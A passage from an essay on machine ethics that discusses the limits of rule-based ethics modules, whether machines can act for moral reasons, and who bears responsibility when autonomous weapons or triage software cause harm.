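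The reply works as long as the measurable sign matches the harm. A casualty with internal bleeding may have a normal pulse at first. An experienced medic who knows that he fell from a roof will keep checking him, but a machine that equates "badly hurt" with an abnormal pulse will move on. Language models are not limited to such fixed signs, but they still need an accurate account of what happened.

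### Exceptions that nobody listed

Rules can include exceptions, as the home-care robot's did. Bonnemains and colleagues describe a motorway where cars must drive at no less than 80 kilometres per hour, but at no more than 30 when there is black ice. They note that such rules are difficult to write because someone has to include every exception.

Some philosophers argue that moral judgement cannot be encoded because morality cannot be codified. On their view, any list of rules will eventually give an answer that a sensible person recognises as wrong. The person cannot be relying on a longer list, which would have exceptions of its own, so good judgement must include an ability that no list contains. The idea goes back to Aristotle, whom Stenseke quotes as saying that practical wisdom also concerns particular cases, "which become familiar from experience".

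Exceptions multiply quickly in a smart home. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* uses utilities that change with the situation. Being able to see is normally worth 10, but at night it is worth nothing, and being awake is worth −1. These values make sense on an ordinary night, but in a fire people have to wake up to escape, and a module that applied double effect strictly would treat waking them as another forbidden means.

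The designers could add a special set of values for fires, in which waking people has no penalty. But their software requires any two situations that can occur together to have the same values wherever both define them, and a fire can happen at night. The designers would have to redefine the night situation as "night without a fire". A gas leak would require another change, and so would a burglary, in which turning on the lights might help the burglar find the residents.

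People already rely on written rules in emergencies. Pilots have checklists for engine failures, and ambulance crews have protocols for sorting casualties, partly because trained people forget things under stress. Even an incomplete list can lead to better decisions than a frightened person would make in two seconds. That is a good argument for using written rules in the emergencies they cover. In other emergencies, a machine that has only the rules lacks the judgement a pilot could use instead.

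A machine could also learn from examples without a written list, but it would have to decide which past cases resemble the new one. Stenseke illustrates the problem with weather forecasts. If each of three days can be sunny or rainy, there are eight possible sequences. Any forecasting method gets all three days right in exactly one sequence, all three wrong in exactly one, and half the days right on average across all eight. A method can do better in practice only by assuming that some patterns are more likely than others.

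In ethics, assuming that a new case resembles earlier ones can itself be a moral judgement. A machine that has learned to respect refusals of help must still judge whether a refusal from a person with a head injury, as in the home-care example, is like the others.

### The same dilemma under three theories

Designers who can define their terms and list the exceptions still need an ethical theory, and the theories conflict. Bonnemains and colleagues wrote formal versions of utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and double effect, and applied all three to the same dilemmas, including the trolley case with the bystander on the bridge.

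They designed the other dilemma themselves. An allied drone is on its way to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens an important ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory in danger. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

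| Decision | Utilitarianism | Duty-based ethics | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the bystander | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Do not push | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Drone shields the civilians | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Drone destroys the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on the method of comparison |

In the bridge case, double effect permits neither decision. Pushing breaks the ban on bad means, while doing nothing lets five people die to spare one, which the researchers treat as disproportionate. A machine that could choose only what this theory permits would have no option left, like the smart home.

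Double effect also stops the drone from shielding the civilians, because losing the drone is bad and is the means of saving them. This is the same mistake as with the lights, where the loss was a little electricity. This result is also stricter than the traditional doctrine. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soldier may throw himself on a grenade because he intends to shield his comrades and only foresees his own death. Philosophers dispute whether this describes his intention correctly, but few would call his act wrong.

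The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on the method used to compare several harms with several benefits. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harming the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. One method requires every harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit, and the attack passes because of the factory. The other requires every benefit to have at least one harm proportionate to it, and the attack fails because no harm is proportionate to saving the drone. With the second method, an extra benefit can make an action unacceptable, which is a good reason not to use it.

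Some of the disagreement in the table comes from the researchers' own choices. Utilitarianism gives a verdict on the drone only with their ranking, which puts harm to people above any damage to property, however large. Duty-based ethics accepts both of the drone's options only because the researchers labelled both of them good. They acknowledge that such choices are subjective, and see it as an advantage of formal models that anyone can find them.

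People who hold different moral theories often agree about what to do. All of them would evacuate a burning house, for example. Anderson and Anderson would let machines decide only where ethicists agree, which includes cases like this one. Bonnemains and colleagues suggest that a machine could show an operator the arguments for each option, including some the operator might have missed. Both ideas are sensible, but neither helps when the theories disagree and there are only three seconds before the missile arrives.

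### Giving each theory a weight

Another response to disagreement is to use several theories at once and weight each by a credence, the probability that it is correct. The machine multiplies each theory's score for an action by the credence and adds up the results:

*V* = Σ*cᵢvᵢ*

Here *cᵢ* is the credence in a theory and *vᵢ* is the score that the theory gives the action. Suppose a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people and could steer towards one person instead. The designers have a credence of 0.6 in consequentialism, which scores each death as −1, and 0.4 in a duty-based theory that forbids steering towards anyone. They score a breach of that duty as −10.

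| Action | Consequentialism (0.6) | Duty-based theory (0.4) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards one person | −1 | −10 | −4.6 |
| Stay on course | −5 | 0 | −3.0 |

The vehicle stays on course and kills five people. But the designers chose the score of −10 for the breach of duty, since the duty-based theory implies only that steering is wrong, not how wrong. If they score the breach as −5 instead, the total for steering becomes −2.6 and the vehicle steers, even though the credences and each theory's ranking of the two actions are unchanged. The result depends on how many deaths a breach of duty is treated as equivalent to, and the vehicle steers whenever that number is below six.

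A large enough score can also let an unlikely theory determine the decision. If the designers had a credence of only 0.01 in the duty-based theory but scored a breach as −1,000, steering would total −10.99 and staying on course −4.95. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Dennis's slides for the FEAR workshop on machine ethics list it among the properties that researchers could check formally.

The usual remedy is to put all the theories on the same scale, for example by giving each theory's best available action a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. This prevents a theory from deciding the outcome just because its numbers are larger. In this case, steering scores 0.6 and staying on course scores 0.4, so the vehicle follows the more credible theory. But the scores would be the same if steering saved 5,000 people rather than five, because the new scale leaves out how much is at stake. Whichever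 method designers choose will affect who dies in some cases, and they would need to defend that choice as they would any other moral rule.

### When there is no time to find the best answer

Exact moral reasoning can take too long, even with an agreed theory and perfect information. For example, a rescue robot at a collapsed building might be able to clear a doorway, lift a beam, carry someone out, or combine these with other actions. The value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts, since lifting the beam may bring down the doorway, so the robot would have to consider every combination to be sure of finding the best plan.

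With *n* possible actions, there are 2*ⁿ* − 1 possible plans if order doesn't matter. Stenseke calculates that four actions give 15 plans, or 64 if their order matters. Ten actions give 1,023, or 9,864,100 if order matters. A computer that assessed a billion plans per second could assess every unordered combination of 30 actions in about a second, but would need 13 days for 50 actions and about 37 years for 60.

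These figures are for a robot that already has the outcome of every plan, but predicting outcomes is also hard. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some events change the probability of others. Stenseke cites proofs that exact prediction with such networks is NP-hard in general, so computer scientists do not expect any method to solve every case quickly as the networks grow. Even finding a good approximation is NP-hard. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

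That conclusion matters less in practice than it may seem, because the proofs concern the worst cases. Stenseke accepts that small problems remain manageable, and many emergencies are small. The aircraft running out of fuel had four landing sites, and Winfield's robot had to choose one of about 30 destinations. If the machine performs a single action, doubling the number of options only doubles the work. Simple rules also save time, and Stenseke thinks moral rules may work best as quick guides to a good enough decision.

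Someone then has to decide what counts as good enough. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation reaches only 50. In a rescue, people may die while the robot looks for a better plan. A sensible design would have an acceptable plan ready almost immediately and replace it only if the robot found a better one in time.

### Which difficulties people share

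A human rescuer cannot compare a billion plans either. Stenseke proposes that human moral thinking has computational limits, and that a moral theory meant to guide people should not demand calculations they cannot perform. The same standard is fair to machines, so a critic who accepts a driver's quick guess should not reject a self-driving car merely because it fails to find the best possible answer.

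People also disagree about moral theories and cannot list every exception. But they are much better at noticing when their reasoning has gone wrong. A firefighter who worked through the five conditions and concluded that nobody may leave a burning house would reject the conclusion and look for a mistake in the conditions. The smart home had nothing to check its answer against. A language model would probably identify the answer as absurd, but the tests of such models found that irrelevant details can change their judgements.

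Replication is another problem specific to machines. One firefighter's misunderstanding affects the fires she attends, while a fault in a popular smart home could trap people in thousands of houses. The manufacturer could correct all the houses with one update, which is easier than retraining thousands of firefighters, but only after someone discovered the fault.

People may also want machines to follow different rules from their own. Bonnemains and colleagues cite a trolley-problem experiment by Malle and colleagues in which participants judged the same behaviour differently depending on whether the agent was a person, a humanoid robot or a robot that looked like a machine. The drone example suggests one reason for wanting different rules. Most people would admire a soldier who threw himself on a grenade but would not demand it of him, whereas Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether a machine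 should simply be expected to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk. Even if programmers could copy a good soldier's moral judgement exactly, it might therefore be wrong for the drone.

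## Whether a machine can judge or only calculate

Some philosophers argue that a rescue robot would lack moral judgement even if it always chose as a good rescuer would. In the demanding sense they have in mind, judging means seeing a fact, such as a stranger's pain, as a reason to do something, and acting because of it. A machine might do the right thing without treating any fact as a reason.

*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) distinguishes a reason why something happened from a reason for which someone acted. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, the oversleeping explains their absence, but they did not stay away for that reason. Similarly, a robot's program and surroundings explain why it moved towards a drowning woman, but leave open whether it moved for the reason that she was drowning.

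### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made the best-known argument of this kind in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons. They also argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, but here they grant the machine much more. As Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, summarises their view, weapons might one day make moral decisions just as good as people's, and it would still be wrong to use them. The argument has roughly these steps:

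1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must take something as counting in favour of the action, which requires attitudes such as beliefs or desires.
3. A machine has no such attitudes.
4. A machine therefore cannot act for the right reasons, however good its choices are.
5. So there is a serious moral objection to letting it decide whom to kill.

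Simpson thinks the argument is unsound, and critics have attacked most of its steps. The first step extends a rule from traditional just war theory, which sets out when and how people may fight. The rule requires leaders to go to war with the right intention. According to Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Purves and colleagues apply it to everything a soldier does on the battlefield, which the traditional theory does not.

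Purves and colleagues defend the extension with two imaginary soldiers, both fighting for a country that is justly defending itself. One is a racist who hates the enemy's ethnic group and welcomes a legal opportunity to kill its members. The other is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in hurting people but does not see harm to others as a reason against an act. Both men spare civilians and use only proportionate force. Purves and colleagues expect most people to be uneasy about sending either of them to war, and they think a machine should cause the same unease.

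The racist is a poor comparison for the machine, because he has a bad motive and the machine has none. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues from this difference that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason may be morally preferable to ordinary soldiers, who are likely to act for the right reasons but may not.

The sociopath is much more like a machine, but some of the unease about him probably comes from suspecting that he will stop obeying the rules. A man who is indifferent to suffering might ignore them once nobody is watching, and he lives among other people. Readers are meant to assume that he always obeys, but their feelings about him may not reflect that assumption. If he would always obey, the remaining complaint is about his character, and it is hard to say whom he has wronged.

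Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), a blog by the legal philosopher John Danaher, gives an example of the harm the requirement could cause. A soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and often misidentifies people, so he selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. A machine that cannot act for moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, preferring the soldier would mean about 15 more wrong targets. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may be better at recognising facts and acting promptly, but say that the machine would still be making moral mistakes. The people in the 15 extra targets could fairly object that their lives matter more than this.

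Purves and colleagues think their objection, that the machine does not act for the right reasons, counts against using it but can be outweighed, for example by a large enough reduction in mistakes. They compare an ordinary landmine with an imaginary one that can recognise and spare civilians. Only the imaginary one chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons, but they accept that it would be better at sparing civilians. Their argument may therefore permit the machine in Danaher's example.

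Another reply is that the right reasons can belong to somebody else. Dombrovszki points out that a military chain of command places much of the responsibility on commanders, and suggests that it may be enough for them to give orders with the right intention. Burri, quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*, argues that a conscientious officer could deploy such weapons only where they can recognise when killing is permissible. This works for situations the officer has foreseen. If the enemy begins to surrender in a way nobody anticipated, a human soldier can supply the judgement missing from the orders, while the machine has only the officer's earlier reasons.

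Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would apply to weapons but not to driverless cars, which most people welcome. They say that cars have a peaceful purpose and will rarely have to make lethal choices. Dombrovszki replies that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, so only wrongful deaths should count in the comparison. He adds that nobody has said how many lethal decisions would be too many. The rarity of such choices also does little to exempt a car's ethics module from the objection, since engineers would install the module to make those choices. Purves and colleagues are willing to accept the wider conclusion that perhaps no autonomous system is fit to make serious moral decisions.

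### Two rescuers

The argument is less persuasive when the machine's job is to save people. Imagine two rescuers who each throw a rope to someone in a river. The first does it because the person will drown otherwise. The second has noticed a television crew and wants to look like a hero. Most of us would admire only the first rescuer, but their throws are equally fast and accurate, and both people in the river survive.

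If the television crew had gone home, the second rescuer might have walked past, so the motive would have made a difference. Acting for the right reason therefore has a practical advantage, because the help depends on the need itself and not on something that happens to accompany it. A robot has no vanity, but it can have a similar weakness. If it responds only to cries for help, it will rescue people who shout and miss someone too exhausted to call out.

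Engineers can test for this weakness by removing the shouting but keeping the danger, then doing the reverse, and checking each time whether the robot responds. A robot that passes many such tests has most of what makes the first rescuer more dependable than the second. Engineers cannot tell from these tests whether the robot acts for a reason in the full sense, but once it has passed them, the answer makes little difference to who is rescued from the river.

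### Weizenbaum on judgement and calculation

The contrast between judging and calculating is older than the debate about autonomous weapons. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it, even though it understood nothing they told it.

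In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, and a programmer can in principle write down how to do it. Choosing requires judgement, which draws on the experience of living a human life and can compare things that have no common unit. His main conclusion was that people should not give computers the job of a judge or a psychiatrist, even if computers could reach the same verdicts, because these jobs call for wisdom that computers do not have.

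The Munich planner for driverless cars decides, in Weizenbaum's sense, when it follows the path that scores best under its weights. Whoever set those weights had to choose, because arithmetic can't determine how much mobility is worth a small risk of injury. On this view, the car, like an automatic brake, applies human judgement rather than replacing it.

That reassuring description does not fit every ethics module. A language model that ranks casualties may compare combinations of injuries, ages and chances of survival that no person has considered. If Weizenbaum is right that such comparisons need judgement, then either the model has judgement or the casualties are ranked without it.

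Weizenbaum's distinction also leaves out drivers who must take over in a sudden emergency and can only react. His warning is much stronger in a courtroom or a therapist's office, where a person would have time to use the wisdom that the computer lacks.

### Whether moral understanding requires feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that machines are not moral agents because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect vulnerable people and sometimes betray its friends, without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz argues that a moral zombie would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble one in the tasks they have taken over from people.

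Her reason is that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. For a machine that feels nothing, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. It cannot care about any of them, so it cannot act for moral reasons. She imagines a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. In her view, the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desire to help and does not know how aching arms feel.

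Véliz also rejects Moor's distinction between explicit ethical agents, which reason about ethics, and full ethical agents, which are also conscious. She holds that they are the same category, because only a sentient being could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. Winfield's robot would then presumably be at most an implicit agent in Moor's typology, even though it compares the harm that each of its moves would do.

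Some of Véliz's supporting claims now look dated. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that algorithms cannot assess the goals people give them. But language models change their answers when people argue with them, and they refuse some tasks on moral grounds. Véliz could reply that an argument is just another input and that the refusals come from training. If no behaviour could count as being persuaded, however, the claim about persuasion adds nothing to the claim about feeling, and her argument depends entirely on the latter.

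Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, answers that claim directly. She imagines a group of philosophers helping computer scientists to build a robot that is a moral agent but has no consciousness, meaning no inner experience of any kind. She then examines four capacities that a moral agent needs, and argues that the robot could have all of them:

- **Action.** Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but these need not involve any feeling. Kaitlyn can believe that Switzerland is a country, and Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without any experience that goes with the belief or the desire.
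- **Moral concepts.** A person can know that sandpaper is rough without ever touching it. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and how pain affects behaviour, even though it would not know how pain feels.
- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** The robot would have to notice morally relevant facts, treat them as counting for or against an action, and act differently if the facts were different.
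- **Moral understanding.** The philosopher Alison Hills lists abilities that show someone understands why an act is wrong. They include following another person's explanation, giving one in their own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Semler argues that these are all abilities to reason.

Her account of action draws on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. A belief, for example, is any state that sensory information produces and that combines with desires to guide behaviour. If functionalism is correct, the third step of the argument by Purves and colleagues is false for at least some possible machines. A robot that believed helping a stranger was right, wanted to do what was right and helped for that reason would be acting for a moral reason. Semler adds that if the problem is that rules cannot capture moral judgement, it concerns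 how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

Véliz and Semler can agree about nearly everything such a robot does, but they disagree about whether knowing everything about pain except how it feels is enough for morality. The few people born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that injuring others is wrong. This seems to favour Semler, but Véliz could point out that these people still feel fear and grief, and so have some experience of suffering.

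Psychopaths, who have little capacity to share other people's feelings, are another disputed example. One interpretation is that they behave badly because moral understanding depends on shared feeling. Semler replies that they may understand morality but lack the motivation to follow it, in which case they would still be moral agents, though bad ones. Neither case involves someone who has never felt anything, so evidence from people is unlikely to settle whether moral understanding depends on feeling.

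Semler acknowledges that feelings help people notice moral problems quickly. Someone who hears a scream does not need to work out that it matters. A machine without feelings would have to be especially good at detecting such signs in other ways. Semler does not claim that any existing system has all four capacities. A language model whose verdict changes when someone adds an irrelevant picture does not seem fully responsive to moral reasons.

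### Morality without a mind

In a 2004 paper, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed an account of moral agency that doesn't depend on inner experience. On their definition, something is a moral agent if it can do moral good or evil, interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without being prompted, and can adapt. They called this "mind-less morality". They count a search-and-rescue dog as a moral agent because it saves lives, even though finding a buried person is a game to the dog and nobody could hold it morally responsible for the result.

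Van Wynsberghe and Robbins denied that a therapy dog has a moral role, so they would presumably refuse to call the rescue dog a moral agent. Both sides could still agree about what the dog does and how to train it, and to that extent they disagree only about what to call it.

*Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* prefers the undemanding definition on practical grounds, because for a robot to work without supervision, people need only its behaviour to conform to moral norms and be open to moral assessment. Véliz objects that a tornado also operates without human help, yet nobody considers it an agent. The comparison is a little unfair, because a tornado does not learn from experience. But Floridi and Sanders's definition would also count an adaptive controller that regularly ran people over as a moral agent, so meeting the definition does not show that a machine is fit to make decisions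 in an emergency.

### Sparrow on whose decision it is

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, makes a different objection, which would apply even to a machine that always gave excellent moral advice. In his main example, a man named Adam has a father in a coma after a car accident. With intensive treatment, the father will probably live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults a phone app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

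Sparrow thinks Adam has been foolish and shallow. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who lets a reliable garage decide how to fix his car. Neither Brian nor Charles has done anything wrong, and they might be foolish to ignore the advice. Sparrow follows the philosopher Raimond Gaita in explaining the difference: a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, but if an app decides for Adam, he has avoided something he had to do himself.

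Sparrow also argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. Adam might learn a great deal from a friend who once had to make the same decision about her own mother, because she has lived with the consequences. In *Can machines be people*, Sparrow connects the seriousness of such claims with the speaker's authority and with emotions such as grief and remorse. An app has no life in which it could have earned that authority, so the same words from it would carry less weight.

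This is convincing about Adam, who has time to think and is deciding about his own father. It is less clear whose dilemma a crash is when the car has no driver and the people in danger are strangers. Sparrow recognises that onboard computers would need to make such split-second decisions. If moral dilemmas have to belong to someone, this one probably belongs to the people who chose the car's software and put the car on the road. Sparrow suggests another possibility, that people should not use AI where no human can accept responsibility for the ethical decisions that arise.

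Medics already rely on triage cards, which have no life experience, to decide which casualties to treat first. A card's authority comes from the experienced people who wrote it and the institution that adopted it. An ethics module with a short written ranking could have the same kind of authority. That authority would be harder to establish for a module that learned its verdicts from millions of anonymous clicks, because no particular person vouches for any of them.

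### What this means for people in danger

A robot's lack of feeling gives a drowning woman no reason to refuse its rope. If the robot could reach her a minute sooner than a lifeguard, she would be unwise to wait for the lifeguard. People do not usually ask whether a lifeguard acted from compassion or for the wages.

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which people were generally averse to machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought that machines lack a complete mind. Because these studies measure attitudes, they cannot show that the aversion is justified. Someone who objects to a machine choosing whom to treat might also still accept treatment from it.

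The person the machine does not rescue may have a better complaint. Suppose a triage system leaves a man until last, and he dies. A medic who made that decision could explain it to his widow, listen to her and be sorry. A machine could report which rule it applied and might produce an apology, but on Véliz's view it would feel no regret. This matters to the widow, though probably not enough to justify a slower system in which more people died. The hospital could partly answer her complaint by having a doctor who approved the priorities talk to her.

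In a later work, *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler imagines reliable artificial moral agents that act from morality rather than merely conforming to it, but are not conscious. She argues that people should still make certain decisions themselves, because the machines would lack affectively felt emotions and would have a different moral status from ours. Her reasons concern relationships and responsibility, and they seem to apply more to ending a parent's life support than to deciding which of two unconscious strangers to pull from a wreck.

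A critic who wants to forbid substituting a machine for a human decision-maker has to show both that machines cannot act for moral reasons and that only someone who acts for moral reasons may make the choice. Purves and colleagues take the second claim from just war theory, where it is already disputed. Rescue work has no comparable tradition of judging a decision by the rescuer's motives. Pulling a person out of a river is a rescue whatever the motive, unlike an act such as forgiveness, which a machine could not perform merely by producing the right words.

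Outside war, then, the objection mostly denies the machine credit for what it does. But if the machine has no reasons of its own, the people who built or deployed it must justify its choices, which requires them to examine its priorities beforehand. Purves and colleagues mention another consequence, a "merit gap", in which a machine performs admirably and there is nobody to praise. They consider this much less serious than having nobody to blame when a machine kills the wrong person.

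## Who is responsible when the machine decides

Suppose a bus crash sends 40 injured people to a hospital with two free operating theatres. The doctors are busy keeping people alive, so the hospital lets its triage software assign the theatres without anyone's approval. The software classifies one man as able to wait, but he is bleeding internally and dies before a theatre is free. If a doctor had made that decision, his widow would know whom to ask about it.

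She may want somebody to take the blame, which means accepting that they did wrong and deserve resentment or punishment. She may want money to replace his income, which a court can order only a legally liable party to pay. Or she may want an explanation. Philosophers call the duty to give one answerability, and it can include a duty to apologise. A surgeon who loses a patient in a risky but sensible operation deserves no blame and may owe no money, but still owes the family an account of why she operated.

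A responsibility gap exists when someone ought to be answerable for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Much of the dispute about these gaps comes from treating blame, liability and answerability as if they always went together.

### Ruling out the programmer, the operator and the machine

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. An operating manual normally transfers control from the manufacturer to the user, because it describes how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible for the damage.

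Matthias argues that this arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning while it operates. He imagines a Mars rover that learns which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars. Neither could have predicted the mistake, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either.

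Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots*. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers blaming the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and finds a problem with each.

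Sparrow accepts that careless programmers are to blame. But careful programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyers take on that risk. A weapon that learns may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

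In the hospital example, this step depends on what the developers did. If they trained the software on records with few cases of internal bleeding and never tested it on such patients, they were negligent, and there is no responsibility gap. If they tested it thoroughly and told the hospital that it misses 2% of these patients, blaming them for one of those misses seems unfair.

Matthias discusses a similar program, which diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its programmers made it err towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse, and he thinks nobody can justly blame them for the errors that remain. Erring towards false alarms is not safe in triage, because a false alarm gives one patient an operating theatre that another needs. The triage system's developers had to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed cases. They can be asked to justify that decision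 even though they could not have predicted this man's death.

The hospital could also refuse software that keeps learning after installation. Matthias thinks many useful machines have to learn on the job, and he gives the good example of a lift system that adapts to a week-long conference on the 34th floor. Triage software has no comparable need to change its criteria from one accident to the next. If the software stays fixed, the developers can test the exact version that will rank the patients, although a neural network is still hard to inspect.

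Sparrow next considers the commanding officer, and argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to punish the officer for what it does. If the weapon were merely unpredictable, the officer would be responsible for its mistakes, as with artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But an autonomous weapon also chooses its own targets, and the officer's orders influence those choices without determining them.

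This is convincing about the doctor on duty, who never saw the ranking. It is less convincing about the medical director, who did not choose to make this man wait but did allow the software that delayed him to assign theatres without approval.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow considers docking its wages, locking it up and destroying it, and argues that none of these would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. The hospital could delete the triage software, and this might protect the next patient, but the widow would hardly think justice had been done. This is the strongest step in the argument for the software that hospitals might use today.

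Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible for what they do. The comparison can also count against his argument. If a commander gave a child a rifle, most people would blame him for the deaths that followed, whether or not he had chosen the victims.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks respect for an enemy demands at least this, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Relatives of hospital patients have the same claim. But with 40 casualties and two operating theatres, somebody has to wait, and few people would blame an exhausted doctor who made the same reasonable mistake as the software. The doctor would, however, have given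 the patient's relatives an explanation.

### Answering for the choice to deploy

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders have enough of it. He defines a person as controlling an outcome if she can give an order and, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't.

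Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who have surrendered. She controlled whether there was a risk that it would bomb someone, since no drone would have been there without her order. But she did not control whether it bombed those soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have attacked someone else or nobody. Himmelreich compares her to a killer whose machine picks one of two victims at random. Nobody would excuse the killer just because he didn't control which victim died.

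The commander, unlike the killer, may have had good intentions. In another of Himmelreich's cases, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger, and both the climber and a ranger die. Whether she is to blame depends on the evidence she had and the care she took. Either way, people can call on her to explain why she took the risk.

Matthias argues that statistics do not settle who is responsible for a machine's error. Even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, he writes, errors are still possible. But if Himmelreich is right, the person who deploys the machine is responsible for its error rate.

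Himmelreich limits his claim to cases in which deploying the machine risks harm and not deploying it does not. That fits a commander who can keep her drone on the ground, but not a hospital, which has to rank its patients somehow and whose doctors misjudge some of them too. The medical director therefore has to justify her decision by comparing the software with the doctors. If she had good evidence that the software would miss 2% of patients with internal bleeding and overstretched doctors would miss 5%, she can give the widow a good answer, though not a consoling one. If she bought the software to save money and never made the comparison, she is to blame.

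Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* and denies that technology creates a gap at all. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new kinds of technology. This is plausible if holding something responsible means demanding a change in its behaviour, because engineers can correct software. It is less plausible for punishment, for the reasons Sparrow gives.

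Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. This would work well for answerability, since the widow would know whom to see, and for liability, since people often agree in advance to pay for losses they do not cause. It works less well for blame, because the director's promise to resign if the software kills someone cannot make her guilty of a mistake she took every reasonable step to prevent.

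These replies are easiest to apply when one identifiable person made the choice. In practice, one company may train the model, another may adapt it for triage, and a hospital committee may approve it. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) list the involvement of many parties as one reason nobody ends up accountable. They add that calling a system "autonomous" can hide the human decisions behind it, such as someone's decision to let it act.

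Organisations had responsibility gaps before they had AI. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual whose fault matched the scale of the disaster. A hospital can reduce the risk of a similar gap by naming one person who must approve its triage software and can refuse it.

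### Whether a gap would do harm

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that responsibility gaps are common, or that they matter much where they exist. An engineer who sends out a driverless vehicle without trying to identify its dangers is plainly to blame if it injures someone, even though she could not predict what it would do. So is anyone who acts recklessly or maliciously. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone has taken proper care, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to say exactly when one does arise and why the machine's autonomy is what removes the blame.

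One worry about responsibility gaps is that developers will stop taking care if nobody can blame them. Königs replies that a developer who stopped taking care would be negligent, so no gap would protect her from blame. This is right in principle, but his reply depends on someone being able to prove the negligence. He sets aside cases in which many people contribute to a harm, where proof is hardest.

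Compensation does not have to wait for such proof. Königs suggests that people may have a moral duty to pay for damage they caused even if they are not to blame for it. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes. The widow could receive a pension from a compensation fund immediately, even if an investigation into the software took years.

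Königs also rejects Sparrow's claim that killing people is disrespectful when no one is responsible for their deaths. He argues that saving even one life matters more than sending a message of respect, and that there are other ways to send it, such as monuments or a minute's silence for those killed. The first argument is strong when the machine does save lives. The second is weak because neither gesture would help relatives find out why someone died.

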